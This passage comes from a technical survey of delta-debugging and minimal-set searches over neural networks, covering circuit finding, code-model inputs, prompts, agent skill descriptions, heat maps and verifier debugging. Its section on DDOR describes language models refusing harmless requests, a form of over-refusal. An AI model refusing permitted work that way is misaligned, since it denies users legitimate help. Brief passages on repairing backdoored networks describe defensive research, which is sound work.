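The simple example allows a search in two rounds. The first removes each of the 1,024 units separately from the full model, all in one batch. The second tests the set of units whose removal broke the behaviour, which contains exactly the needed units. In a real model, this shortcut fails because some units back up others. If either of two units is enough to preserve the behaviour, removing just one doesn't break it, so the second round tests a set that lacks both.

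### A measured trade-off

Hadad and colleagues compared three searches on their 31-neuron digit network, looking for a separate circuit for each of 50 images. The first was binary search, and the second was a single greedy pass. The third looked for small breaking sets, then computed a smallest set that includes at least one member of each (a minimum hitting set). Each test required a formal proof that the circuit stays close to the full model over a small range of inputs. This took far longer than a forward pass, and they stopped any test after 30 seconds.

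Binary search was faster than the greedy pass but left larger circuits. The hitting-set search was the slowest, but its result gradually approached the smallest possible size.

Most of the difference in time comes from the number of tests. Binary search needs at most five, which would take two and a half minutes if each ran to the limit. On the same assumption, the greedy pass would take 16 minutes for its 31 tests, and the hitting-set search would take about 42 hours for its 4,991, one for each group of up to three neurons. However, the hitting-set tests are independent, and Hadad and colleagues divided them among 14 parallel workers, which would reduce the 42 hours to about three.

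That search quickly becomes impractical as models grow. Among 1,024 units there are about 179 million groups of up to three units, while a greedy pass takes 1,024 tests.

### Ranking by gradients

The gradient ranking described earlier as a starting order for binary search can also replace the search. The user keeps the k components with the highest scores, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass according to Cirillo and colleagues.

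Ranking connections by gradient saves a lot of computation, but the resulting circuits can be poor. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, compared one such ranking, edge attribution patching, with ACDC and their own method, Edge Pruning. They tested the methods on GPT-2 Small, using a task that requires working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. All the circuits left out 96.6 per cent of the connections, and every run used one H100 graphics processor.

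| Method | Time, 200 examples | KL divergence | Time, 100,000 examples | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ranking | 21 seconds | 3.47 | 3.4 hours | 3.78 |
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 0.92 | not run | – |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 0.25 | 51 minutes | 0.20 |

Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of about 0.69, so at this size both the gradient ranking and ACDC did worse than guessing. ACDC's running time roughly doubled when the number of examples rose from 200 to 400. At that rate, 100,000 examples would take more than 100 days.

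The gradient ranking scores each connection without considering which others will remain. Using more examples does not fix this, and the ranking's divergence was slightly higher with 100,000 examples than with 200. The three methods had closer results on simpler tasks, such as predicting "he" or "she" from a name.

### Learning a mask

Edge Pruning keeps the speed of gradients but lets the choices influence one another. Each connection gets an adjustable number z between 0 and 1, called a mask. If a is what the connection normally carries and a′ is the substitute, the receiving node gets

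z·a + (1 − z)·a′.

A connection is intact when its mask z is 1 and ablated when z is 0. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts all the masks together to lower the KL divergence from the full model, while a penalty pushes the share of removed connections towards a target. After training, connections whose masks fall below a cut-off such as 0.5 are removed and the rest are kept.

Bhaskar and colleagues found it difficult to remove enough of the model by masking connections alone. They solved this by adding a mask for each node, which can switch off all its outgoing connections at once. Masking a node resembles removing a block in delta debugging, except that the model's structure determines the blocks. On the same task, Edge Pruning found a circuit as faithful as an ACDC circuit that had more than 2.65 times as many connections.

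Edge Pruning's time in the table hardly changes with the number of examples because Bhaskar and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed. The method also works on much larger models. CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million connections, so ACDC would need 3.88 million tests, each on a model over 100 times the size of GPT-2 Small. Using 32 H100 processors, Edge Pruning found a circuit of 1,041 connections in CodeLlama-13B that evaluated true-or-false expressions with 79.25 per cent accuracy, against 82 per cent for the full model. For small datasets, a gradient ranking is still much faster.

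Masks can also select learned features. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim research report, applies them to sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers placed four autoencoders about ten layers apart in Gemma 9B and trained the masks so that the circuit's preference for the right answer over a wrong one matched the full model's. One circuit recovered 95 per cent of the model's performance with fewer than 20 features.

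They compared learned masks with integrated gradients, a ranking method that adds up gradients along a path from the original activation to the substitute instead of using the gradient at one point. Integrated gradients recovered at most half of the model's performance on predicting what Python prints when a program looks up a dictionary key. Learned masks did much better on that task, but the two methods were closer on choosing between "is" and "are".

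Neither rankings nor masks guarantee minimality. Mask training stops when the balance between divergence and size no longer improves much, without a check that each remaining component is necessary. The user also doesn't directly set how much the behaviour may change. The strength of the penalty determines the mask's size, so finding the smallest mask that meets a given threshold requires training several with different penalties. The ten masks trained this way in the Gemma experiments were at least consistent, in that features in the smaller circuits almost always appeared in the larger ones.

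Masks can also find a set that performs the task in a way the full model does not. Conmy and colleagues tried an earlier mask-learning method and a gradient ranking of heads on reset networks, which should lack the trained ability. With zero ablation, both methods could still reduce the divergence, which suggests they are more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that do not exist. The Gemma researchers checked for this by ablating their circuit for choosing between "is" and "are" in the full model, and the preference for the right verb disappeared.

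Once a mask has removed most of the model, greedy pruning can supply the missing guarantee, as it can after a binary search, provided the remaining circuit passes the preservation test. One pass over the 1,041 connections left in CodeLlama-13B would take 1,041 tests instead of 3.88 million.

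## Delta debugging of model inputs

Researchers first applied delta debugging to neural networks by shrinking the input and leaving the model intact. The components are pieces of the input, such as the words and symbols of a program, and the preservation test checks whether the model still makes the same prediction. This needs no access to the model's internals. Removal is also often simpler, because the search can delete a piece of text and join what remains, without needing a substitute value.

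### Whether a detector needs the bug

Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, studied networks that classify C functions as vulnerable or healthy. Such a network can score well by relying on something that happens to be more common in the vulnerable examples, such as a variable name. To check for this, they took functions that a network had correctly flagged as vulnerable and used ddmin to shorten each one while preserving that prediction. They then checked whether the remaining code still contained the bug.

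A shortened function passed their test only if it compiled, the network still flagged it, and it contained either the original bug or no bug. The last condition matters because deleting code can create new bugs, and a network that flagged one of those would be right. They checked for bugs mainly with Infer, a program that analyses code without running it.

They tested a convolutional, a recurrent and a graph network on three sets of functions. Two sets are artificial: s-bAbI, with about 475,000 functions, and Juliet, with 118,000. The third has 6,728 functions from open-source projects such as OpenSSL. Average reductions ranged from 39 to 46 per cent.

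Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that a network flags. Signal-aware recall, which Suneja and colleagues introduced, counts a flagged function only if its bug is still present after the reduction. The table gives both for the graph network, and the drop from recall to signal-aware recall was similar for the other two networks.

| Functions | Recall | Signal-aware recall |
|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | 99.7% | 62.7% |
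| Juliet | 99.9% | 76.8% |
| Open-source projects | 69.8% | 60.8% |

The graph network still flagged 37 per cent of the vulnerable functions in s-bAbI after ddmin had deleted the bug. The three networks agreed on which functions kept their bugs more often on the artificial sets, with an overlap of at least 91 per cent, than on real code, where the overlap was 49 per cent. Suneja and colleagues suspect that all three networks had learned the same quirks of the artificial data. The compiler may explain some of the agreement, since it ruled out the same deletions for every network.

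Signal-aware recall can overstate how much a network relies on the bug, because the network might still flag a smaller set than the one ddmin returns, even if that set lacks the bug. The search also failed to shorten 534 of the 3,775 Juliet functions that the convolutional network had correctly flagged, in 476 cases because they needed Windows files that were missing on the Linux test machine. These functions still contain their bugs, so they can raise the measured recall even if the network was responding to something else.

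Readers can easily overinterpret a low figure as well. If a network flags any function that contains either the bug or some unrelated cue, as in the OR pattern described earlier, the search may delete the bug and keep the cue. This proves that the bug was not necessary for the network to flag the function, but it could still have been sufficient.

### Why valid syntax changes the search

The following function, which Suneja and colleagues use as an example, has 30 tokens (words, numbers and symbols):

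```
void foo(int a) {
    int b = 10;
    int buf[10];    // slots 0 to 9
    a + 3;          // result never used
    buf[b] = 1;     // writes to slot 10, outside buf
}
```

The search tests only complements, and its first 12 tests go as follows.

| Test | Blocks | Deleted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | `void foo(int a) { int b = 10; int buf[` | does not compile |
| 2 | 2 | `10]; a + 3; buf[b] = 1; }` | does not compile |
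| 3 | 4 | `void foo(int a) {` | does not compile |
| 4 | 4 | `int b = 10; int buf` | does not compile |
| 5 | 4 | `[10]; a + 3;` | does not compile |
| 6 | 4 | `buf[b] = 1; }` | does not compile |
| 7 | 8 | `void foo(` | does not compile |
| 8 | 8 | `int a)` | does not compile |
| 9 | 8 | `{ int b =` | does not compile |
| 10 | 8 | `10; int buf` | does not compile |
| 11 | 8 | `[10];` | does not compile |
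| 12 | 8 | `a + 3;` | compiles, still flagged |

Test 12 succeeds because a block happens to match a whole statement. Three more deletions succeed, the last in test 45. The result still contains the overflow, which counts in the network's favour.

The compiler rejects the first 11 candidates, so the search does not run the network on them. Without the compiler, the network might have flagged half of the function on its own, and the search would then have discarded 15 tokens at once.

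Requiring valid syntax also makes the test non-monotone. A later paper, *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection* (Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021), reduces the same function and at one point deletes `= 1`, leaving `buf[b];`, which compiles and still reaches outside the array. Deleting only the equals sign or only the 1 would break the syntax, so whether the search can remove the pair depends on where the block boundaries fall.

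The remaining code also becomes harder to interpret, because a token may survive only to keep the code compilable. In one Juliet function, a loop copies 11 characters into a buffer with room for 10. The reduced version lost the copying but kept an empty loop, `for(;;)`, and the convolutional network still flagged it. The loop may have influenced the network, or it may have stayed because removing any single token of `for(;;)` breaks the syntax.

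### SIVAND and the choice of unit

At about the same time, *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, 2021) introduced a similar method called SIVAND, which requires valid syntax only if the model cannot run without it. The paper tests SIVAND on two tasks. In the first, Code2Vec and Code2Seq, which need code that parses, predict the name of a Java method from its body. In the second, a recurrent network and a transformer, which accept any sequence of tokens, look for a wrongly used variable in a Python function. The averages below come from 1,000 Java methods and 2,000 Python functions for which the predictions were correct.

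| Model | Deletable tokens removed | Candidates tried | Candidates that kept the prediction | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Vec | 62% | 351 | 34 | 106 s |
| Code2Seq | 61% | 355 | 34 | 59 s |
| Recurrent network | 94% | 237 | 31 | 4 s |
| Transformer | 89% | 241 | 30 | 3 s |

In the Python task, the search had to keep every occurrence of a variable, and almost nothing else was necessary. For Code2Vec, it was mostly the parser that limited the reduction. On average, the parser rejected 314 of the 351 candidates, and only about three of the rest changed the prediction. The 38 per cent of tokens that remained therefore reflects Java's grammar more than how much code the model needs.

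One method in the Java data sets up a screen in an Android app by calling the parent class's version of itself, `super.onCreate`, and then loading a screen layout. Code2Vec correctly names it onCreate. Deleting single characters reduced the method to `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`, for which the model still gave onCreate a probability of 0.79. The deletions removed every sign of Android and the word `super`, which would tell a programmer that the method overrides one of the same name. The body kept only a call that contains the correct name. The probability did not fall steadily during the reduction. It was 0.46 after 18 steps and back up to 0.86 after 27.

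The two Python models could make the same prediction from different parts of the input. In one function, a call uses the variable `mtime` where it should use `name`, before the function has assigned `mtime` a value. The recurrent network's reduced input centred on the faulty call, while the transformer's centred on the later line that assigns the value.

The unit of deletion can change the explanation even for a single model. Code2Vec correctly names another method "main". Deleting whole nodes of the syntax tree reduced the method to `void f(String args) {}`, which suggests that the model relied on the argument. Deleting characters instead left code that included a call to something named `Main`, which suggests that the model relied on the body. Each remainder is enough for the model to predict "main", so neither shows which clue mattered more in the full method.

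On average, 65 per cent of the input could be deleted without changing an incorrect prediction, compared with 63 per cent for a correct one. The size of the remaining input therefore does not indicate whether the prediction is right.

### Images

Images have no syntax to preserve, but the search has to overwrite pixels instead of deleting them. In *Understanding Neural Networks Properties by Testing and Specification Mining*, Xu (2024) tested a small four-layer network on images of handwritten digits and painted pixels black to match the background. The search tested only complements and, when several passed, chose the one for which the network's probability for the correct digit was highest.

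When the test required only the right label, a few scattered pixels were enough. In Xu's examples, the network gave the right digit a probability of 0.11 to 0.13, barely above the 0.1 that an even split between ten digits would give. When the required probability was raised to 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, more pixels remained and the digits were easier to recognise. Dividing the pixels into adjacent, interleaved or random blocks made no major difference.

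Xu then tried a much stricter test, in which every neuron had to stay on or off as it was for the original image. The digits now kept their shape, even compared with images reduced to the same probability. Xu concludes that these on-off patterns capture features that people also recognise. However, the comparison did not equalise the number of pixels, and a test with a condition for every neuron would probably keep more of the image.

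### Few-shot examples

Recent work applies ddmin to language model prompts, where a shorter input also saves money. A few-shot prompt shows the model worked examples before the actual question. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) used a method called DD-FSM to shorten a 1,749-character few-shot prompt that shows how to translate two requests for Python functions into logical expressions. They ran the search on six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, at two temperatures (settings for how random the output is).

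A shortened text passed only if the model translated two new inquiries exactly as it did with the full text, twice in a row. A candidate that passed therefore needed four model answers, while one that failed on the first answer needed only one. Alfageeh and colleagues do not report the total number of model calls or the smallest piece the search could delete. If the pieces were single characters, the final check alone would take at least 223 tests for the shortest result and 1,077 for the longest.

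On average, the search deleted 65.3 per cent of the characters, from 38.4 per cent for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B. It deleted the largest share, 72.6 per cent, from notes on how the second request differs from the first, and only 42.6 per cent from labels such as P1.

Larger models tolerated more deletion, with each additional ten billion parameters associated with 4.3 percentage points more. Alfageeh and colleagues found that model family explained 91 per cent of the variance in the results, compared with 54 per cent for size. But their analysis puts each of the six models in its own category, so the higher figure mainly reflects how similar each model's two results were.

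In ten fresh runs at temperature 0, four of the six models matched their full-prompt answers every time when given their own shortened text. At temperature 0.5, three did. The other models' shortened texts failed in some runs because the search had accepted them after only two matching runs, which is a weak check. If runs are independent, a text that works 70 per cent of the time passes both runs 49 per cent of the time, so a search that tries many candidates is likely to accept some such texts.

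### Skill descriptions for agents

A skill is a set of instructions that an AI agent loads when a task requires them. The agent chooses which skills to load by reading a short description of each. In *SkillReducer*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) used ddmin to shorten these descriptions and other methods to shorten the instructions.

A language model splits the skill description into clauses that each express one idea, such as "JWT authentication", and the search uses these clauses as its units. The test gives another model six skills, and it must choose the right one for every query in a set. Four of the five alternatives are the existing skills with wording most similar to the target's. A language model writes the fifth to be easily confused with the target. In one case, the search found that a marketing skill didn't need its list of trigger phrases, because the features named elsewhere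 in the description were enough. With some rewording, the description shrank from 87 tokens to 32.

SkillReducer removed an average of 48 per cent of the tokens from the descriptions of 600 skills. But 429 of the skills had a very short description or none, so SkillReducer generated one and then shortened it. For the 171 skills with a longer description, the average reduction was 56.5 per cent. These figures include tokens saved by rewording clauses after ddmin had finished, so deletion alone removed fewer tokens.

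Gao and colleagues then tested the shortened descriptions in a real coding agent, Claude Code. It did not use 64 of the skills even with their original descriptions. Of the other 536, 252 worked with the shortened description unchanged, 245 needed some deleted clauses restored, and 39 needed the full original. They report that all 536 kept working, but this was guaranteed because they restored the original whenever a shortened description still failed. It is more informative that the simulated test had allowed too much deletion for 53 per cent of the 536 skills.

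Shortening only the descriptions hardly changed task performance, lowering the average score on 50 skills from 0.939 to 0.925. The whole process, including the work on the instructions, takes about 20 to 40 model calls per skill. Gao and colleagues don't report a separate count for ddmin.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to all these searches is that they end with inputs unlike any in the model's training data. Training does little to ensure sensible predictions on such inputs, but a classifier must give every input a label. It might predict the name onCreate for a stub of code for reasons that did not affect its prediction for the full method. The same objection applies to sufficient input subsets, described earlier.

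Suneja and colleagues required compilable code partly for this reason, since they thought it unfair to judge a network on random fragments. This requirement only partly helps, because code with an empty `for(;;)` loop compiles but isn't typical of what programmers write.

A common reply is that failures on strange inputs are still informative. This is most convincing for the vulnerability detectors, because a reduced function still has a correct label. If it compiles and contains no bug, an alarm is a mistake, however odd the code looks. These results therefore support the claim that the detectors raise false alarms on bug-free code, but they do not establish how often this would happen with code that people write.

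Suneja and colleagues showed in 2021 that training can reduce these mistakes. They added correctly labelled reduced functions to the training data, half as many as there were functions in the original s-bAbI set. The graph network's signal-aware recall rose to almost 96 per cent of its ordinary recall, more than twice the earlier share. Adding ordinary functions instead brought no such gain. On the open-source code, the share improved by only 13 per cent. The large gain on s-bAbI may mean that the network learned to detect the bug, or only that it adapted to short, odd functions like those in the test.

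The reply is weaker for SIVAND, because a model can't get the name of `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}` wrong in any useful sense. Rabin and colleagues conclude that their models take shortcuts and that whether a function is complete and well formed barely affects the predictions. The reduced programs show that a few tokens are enough for the prediction. Showing that the prediction on the original program depended on those tokens would require removing them from that program and testing the model again.

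Rabin and colleagues offer some indirect evidence of a connection. Three of their models use attention, which weights parts of the input. On average, 64 to 86 per cent of the tokens in a remainder were also among the tokens with the highest weights in the full program.

Very little can be concluded from Xu's label-only images, because the network's prediction on them was close to an even guess. They do show that checking only the label is too loose a test for this model.

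For prompts, the objection matters more when researchers use the remainder to explain what a prompt contributes than when users only want a shorter text that works, which they can check directly. One way to investigate is to give a text shortened for one model to another. At temperature 0, Alfageeh and colleagues got usable output from 22 of 30 such pairings, and those 22 had an average accuracy of 78 per cent. Longer remainders generally transferred better. The text shortened for Qwen-2.5-32b worked perfectly for that model but for none of the other five, so it probably relied on a peculiarity of the model. Even the texts that transferred well came from a single few-shot example tested on two inquiries, which is too little to show what such prompts need in general.

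Deletion can also change which answer is right. *DDOR* (2026) uses delta debugging to find the words that make a language model refuse a harmless request. One request is for a misleading email for a security training exercise, and the search reduces it to "create misleading". Those two words are enough to cause a refusal, but the search has deleted the purpose that made the request harmless. Refusing the fragment may therefore be reasonable, even though refusing the full request is a mistake.

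## Delta debugging of internal units

When delta debugging shrinks an input, the network has to classify a fragment unlike its training data. DD-CAM, which Khadka and colleagues released in February 2026, keeps the input image whole and removes components inside the network. It looks for a 1-minimal set of feature maps, or of image patches in a vision transformer, that keeps the top class. The search over internal components is new. Khadka and colleagues also call DD-CAM the first application of delta debugging to explaining vision models, but Xu had already used the method to shrink images of digits in 2024.

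### From activations to a heat map

DD-CAM belongs to a family of methods called class activation mapping, which turn the activations of a late layer into a heat map of the image regions that support a class. Grad-CAM, the best known, weights each feature map by a gradient. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM get their weights by rerunning the network with parts of it changed. All of them add up every map, which Khadka and colleagues blame for cluttered pictures. DD-CAM adds up only the maps in its 1-minimal set, in four steps:

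1. Run the network once on the image. Store the top class and the activations of the last layer before the classifier. In a vision transformer, store the 196 patches as they enter the final transformer block.
2. Set a block of these components to zero and rerun only the layers after them. In ResNet-50, that means one averaging step and one matrix multiplication.
3. Discard the block if the top class stays the same, and continue with the complement-only version of ddmin described earlier until the set is 1-minimal.
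4. Give each remaining component a weight, add up the weighted activations, rescale the sum to run from 0 to 1, and stretch it to the size of the image.

The published pseudocode needs an added check that stops the search when one component is left. Without it, the search would split that component into two blocks, one of them empty. Removing the empty block changes nothing, so the test would always pass and the search would restart forever.

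The weights come from removing each component of the final set S in turn. If y is the logit of the predicted class in the full model, and yᵢ is its logit when the network keeps S without component i, then

δᵢ = y − yᵢ and wᵢ = δᵢ / Σⱼ δⱼ,

where the sum runs over the components in S. The last round of delta debugging has already tested all of these sets, so a program that stored the logits needs no further runs.

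Each δ is measured from the full model, so it includes everything the model lost when the search discarded the other maps. The published weights therefore become more equal as the search discards more. Suppose the full logit is 10 and keeping only the two maps in S reduces it to 6, with 3 from map A, 1 from map B and 2 from the bias. Removing A from S gives a drop of 7 from the full logit and removing B a drop of 5, so the weights are 0.58 and 0.42. Measured from the logit of S, the drops would be 3 and 1 and the weights 0.75 and 0.25.

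The weights also track the predicted class's logit, while the search tests whether the label stays the same. A feature map may be in the set only because it suppresses a rival class. Removing it changes the label without changing the originally predicted class's logit, so the heat map can understate the importance of a feature map that the decision depends on.

The stretching in step 4 blurs the result, which Khadka and colleagues list as a limitation. For a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, ResNet-50's last maps are seven by seven grids, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels.

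### Results on photographs and chest X-rays

In their first experiment, Khadka and colleagues compared DD-CAM with seven other heat-map methods, using eight trained networks and 2,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for image classification. ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and Inception-v3 have linear heads, in which one layer turns the averaged maps into class scores. Three VGG networks have several layers in their heads, with ReLU units between them. The other two networks are vision transformers.

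The scores measure how the network responds to the highlighted part of the image. The average drop is the confidence lost when the heat map replaces the full image. Coherency measures how consistent the network is between the two, and complexity measures how much of the image the heat map highlights. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three, with drop and complexity subtracted from 1 so that higher is better. The table compares DD-CAM with the competing method that had the best combined score in each group, and with Ablation-CAM on the linear heads.

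| Networks | Method | Combined score | Average drop | Coherency | Complexity | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear heads | DD-CAM | 0.809 | 0.139 | 0.988 | 0.214 | 1.54 |
| Linear heads | Grad-CAM | 0.801 | 0.153 | 0.979 | 0.252 | 0.02 |
| Linear heads | Ablation-CAM | 0.780 | 0.192 | 0.958 | 0.220 | 1.55 |
| VGG | DD-CAM | 0.787 | 0.161 | 0.983 | 0.217 | 1.83 |
| VGG | Recipro-CAM | 0.775 | 0.174 | 0.976 | 0.282 | 0.02 |
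| Vision transformers | DD-CAM | 0.799 | 0.083 | 0.995 | 0.201 | 1.93 |
| Vision transformers | Score-CAM | 0.810 | 0.153 | 0.864 | 0.288 | 4.09 |

With two further scores included, DD-CAM came first in 15 of 18 comparisons (six scores for each of three groups). Many margins are tiny. On the VGG networks, for example, DD-CAM's heat maps raised the network's confidence for 31.20 per cent of images, and XGrad-CAM's did so for 31.13 per cent. The tables give only averages, without any measure of spread, so it is hard to tell which of the small differences would hold in a second sample of images. On the linear heads, Grad-CAM comes within 0.008 of DD-CAM's combined score in about a sixtieth of the time.

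DD-CAM's one loss on the combined score looks doubtful. On the vision transformers, it beats Score-CAM on all three component measures but has a lower combined score. This could happen if DD-CAM did very badly on a few images, but Score-CAM's figures are inconsistent. The harmonic mean of its three averages is 0.802, and computing the score for each image or model before averaging cannot raise it. Its combined score of 0.810 is therefore too high, unless one of the three averages is wrong.

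The second experiment used 1,000 chest X-rays in which radiologists had drawn boxes around the signs of disease, and a DenseNet-121 network trained on X-rays. Overlap is the area shared by the highlighted region and the box, divided by the area they cover together. DD-CAM's overlap averaged 0.263, against 0.181 for Recipro-CAM, the next best method, and 0.060 for Grad-CAM. DD-CAM covered 69 per cent of the boxed area, compared with 57 per cent for Recipro-CAM, and always highlighted a single region.

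These are clear margins, although only 31 per cent of what DD-CAM highlighted lay inside a radiologist's box. This overlap depends on the network as well as the explanation. If the network detects a disease from something outside the box, such as a tube that sick patients often have, an accurate heat map should score badly.

Neither experiment reports the size of the sets, and a heat map built from twice as many maps could score just as well. The comparison with Ablation-CAM comes closest to testing whether selection helps. Ablation-CAM also weights maps by the effect of zeroing them, but it keeps them all. DD-CAM did better on the linear heads, with an average drop of 0.139 against 0.192, but the two methods also normalise their weights differently.

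The tables don't give the number of tests either, and there is no greedy search to compare with. A greedy pass would take 512 tests on a VGG network and 196 on a vision transformer, but it is unknown whether removing blocks took fewer. The running times don't settle this, because Ablation-CAM reruns the whole network while DD-CAM reruns only the end of it. DD-CAM took 1.8 seconds on the VGG networks and 1.9 on the transformers, compared with 1.2 and 6.9 for Ablation-CAM.

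### One pass when contributions add up

Khadka and colleagues remove blocks on only five of the eight networks. On the three with linear heads, they make a single greedy pass, trying each map once, in order. They argue that one test per map is enough because the maps in such a network contribute independently. They state that this version guarantees 1-minimality, as full delta debugging does.

The guarantee doesn't follow. In a linear head, what a map adds to the winner's lead over a rival is indeed the same whatever else the network keeps. But the test asks whether the total lead is positive, and the total changes as other maps go. Suppose there is one rival class and three maps contribute +2, +2 and −3 to the lead, which is therefore 1. The pass tries them in that order:

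- Without the first map, the lead is −1, so the pass keeps it.
- Without the second, the lead is again −1, so the pass keeps that too.
- Without the third, the lead is 4, so the pass removes it.

The pass ends with both positive maps, although either alone gives a lead of 2. The result isn't even quasi-minimal, since removing either map leaves a set that still passes the test. Full delta debugging on the same three maps ends with only one of them.

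The claim holds if no map contributes negatively, because the test is then monotone. It also holds if there is only one rival and the pass tries removing the negative maps first. In the example, the pass would remove the −3 map, then one of the +2 maps, and keep the other.

A second pass also fixes the problem when there is only one rival. The first pass removes every map with a negative contribution, because removing one widens the lead. The remaining maps all help, so the test is then monotone and the second pass ends with a subset-minimal set.

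ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the winner has 999 rivals, and a map can help against one while hurting against another. Two passes may then fall short. Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog", its rivals are "fox" and "wolf", and four maps make these contributions:

| Map | Lead over fox | Lead over wolf |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −1 |
| B | −4 | +4 |
| C | 0 | −4 |
| D | +2 | +2 |
| All four | +1 | +1 |

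The first pass has to keep A, which offsets B against the fox, and B, which offsets C against the wolf. It then removes C and keeps D. The second pass still has to keep A because B is present, but it can then remove B because C is gone. The third pass removes A and leaves D, which was enough from the start. Any greedy search with a test that isn't monotone has to repeat its passes until one of them removes nothing.

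Extra passes would take almost no time on a linear head. A program can compute the product of each map's average and its weight for every class in advance, which for ResNet-50 gives a table of 2,048 rows and 1,000 columns. Each test then subtracts one row from the current class scores and finds the largest, without running the network. There is little reason to stop after one pass, and the published sets for these three networks may contain maps that a second pass would have removed.

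### Neurons behind a defect

DD-CAM preserves a label, whereas IDNN, a debugging method from 2024, is meant to remove unwanted behaviour. It looks for a minimal set of neurons responsible for a defect and freezes their outputs to try to remove the defect without retraining the network. It targets backdoors, unfair predictions, and classes on which the network performs badly. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in the training data, such as classifying any traffic sign with a certain pattern of pixels as a stop sign.

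IDNN borrows the idea of isolating a failure from software debugging, but the neurons it seeks form a breaking set for the defect, not a sufficient set. They must also be neurons that the network can spare. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, write the requirements for a repair as two conditions. If V measures the defect, such as the share of triggered images that go to the attacker's class, then

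V(repaired network) ≤ τ and accuracy falls by at most ε.

The two conditions conflict, because freezing more neurons tends to weaken the backdoor but also lowers accuracy. Freezing none leaves the backdoor in place and freezing all of them destroys the network, so the sets that meet both conditions lie in between. Delta debugging therefore can't start from the full set here, although it does in DD-CAM. Another method, such as a ranking, has to supply a frozen set that meets both conditions, which delta debugging can then shrink by unfreezing blocks.

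*CL-Guard*, a defence against backdoors, first scores each neuron's contribution to the prediction. It then builds a set of neurons that matter for normal predictions, trying to leave out those that serve the backdoor. It builds this set by recursive partitioning, which resembles the way delta debugging splits blocks.

Freezing a neuron that contributes to a bias may also remove a useful function. Sun and colleagues instead locate suspicious neurons and adjust their weights with an evolutionary search. Their method scored up to 11.82 per cent better than IDNN on a measure that combines the repair of unfairness with the accuracy the network retains. The two methods also choose neurons differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from adjusting weights instead of freezing neurons.

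### Shrinking a network to debug its verifier

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network never gives a forbidden output for any input in some range. If it finds an input that produces one, it returns that input as a counterexample. Verifiers also have bugs, which are hard to trace when they appear only on a network with hundreds of neurons. Elsaleh and Katz (2023) introduced DelBugV, which shrinks the network for as long as the verifier's error persists.

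A smaller network passes the test if the verifier returns a counterexample that is false when the network runs on it, or if the verifier disagrees with a second verifier that the developer trusts. The step fails if either verifier times out or reports an error.

DelBugV simplifies the network in three ways:

- It replaces the ReLU units between two fully connected layers with fixed linear functions and merges the layers into one. A unit that is on for the counterexample passes its input through unchanged from then on, and a unit that is off always outputs zero.
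- It does the same for convolutional layers, after rewriting them as fully connected ones.
- It merges two neurons of the same layer into one.

Each change preserves the network's output on the counterexample. In one of Elsaleh and Katz's examples, two neurons have values of 4 and 2 and connect to the output with weights of 0.25 and 2, so together they contribute 1 + 4 = 5. The merged neuron gets their average value, 3, and an outgoing weight of 5/3, so it also contributes 5.

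If the original counterexample is genuine, it stays genuine after every step, apart from rounding, so a verifier that still reports no counterexample is still wrong. Elsaleh and Katz worry about a flip, in which the faulty verifier becomes right and the trusted one wrong while the two continue to disagree. They consider this unlikely because each step changes the network only locally, and they suggest using several trusted verifiers as a further safeguard. A similar problem arose in the troff search, where a loose test let the search drift from one bug to another.

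DelBugV was tested on 13 disagreements between verifiers in a 2021 competition. Eleven involved networks of 310 neurons from a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. DelBugV cut these to between 6 and 13 neurons. It cut the largest network, a convolutional one, from 9,326 neurons to 12. The average reduction was 96.8 per cent, about two thirds of it from fixing ReLU units.

The order of the steps affected the number of tests much more than the final size. In a separate trial on five networks, Elsaleh and Katz used only neuron merging. 37.2 per cent of the attempted merges succeeded when they took pairs in an arbitrary order, compared with 75.9 per cent when they started with neurons that were off for the counterexample and paired neurons with similar values. Both orders removed 96.0 per cent of the neurons on average.

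DelBugV stops when none of its simplification steps works, so its result is 1-minimal with respect to those steps. But the result isn't a sufficient set in the sense used for circuits, because its neurons are blends of the original neurons with new weights, and they preserve a fault in the verifier, which is a separate program. The small network can help a developer find that fault, but it is almost no help in understanding how the original network works.

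### Heads and neurons in language models

No published work up to late 2026 appears to have run ddmin on a language model's components to find a sufficient set. Alfageeh et al. and Gao et al. use ddmin with language models, but only to shorten the input text. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) comes closest, with a search for attention heads to remove.

That study tries to give language models the symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language that follows brain damage. In Broca's aphasia speech becomes broken and ungrammatical, while in Wernicke's it stays fluent but stops making sense. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of patients and healthy speakers, together with examples of ordinary machine gibberish. Their search, CLAMP, has a model tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich, and looks for heads whose ablation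 makes the classifier assign the output to the target condition with a probability above 0.5.

CLAMP begins by ablating each head alone and ranking the heads by the classifier's probability. It then ablates the top one, the top two, and so on until the probability passes 0.5. Many of the heads collected this way have no effect. In Llama-2-13B-chat, 1,305 of the 1,600 heads leave the Cinderella story unchanged word for word when ablated alone. These heads tie in the ranking, so the search adds them in order of layer.

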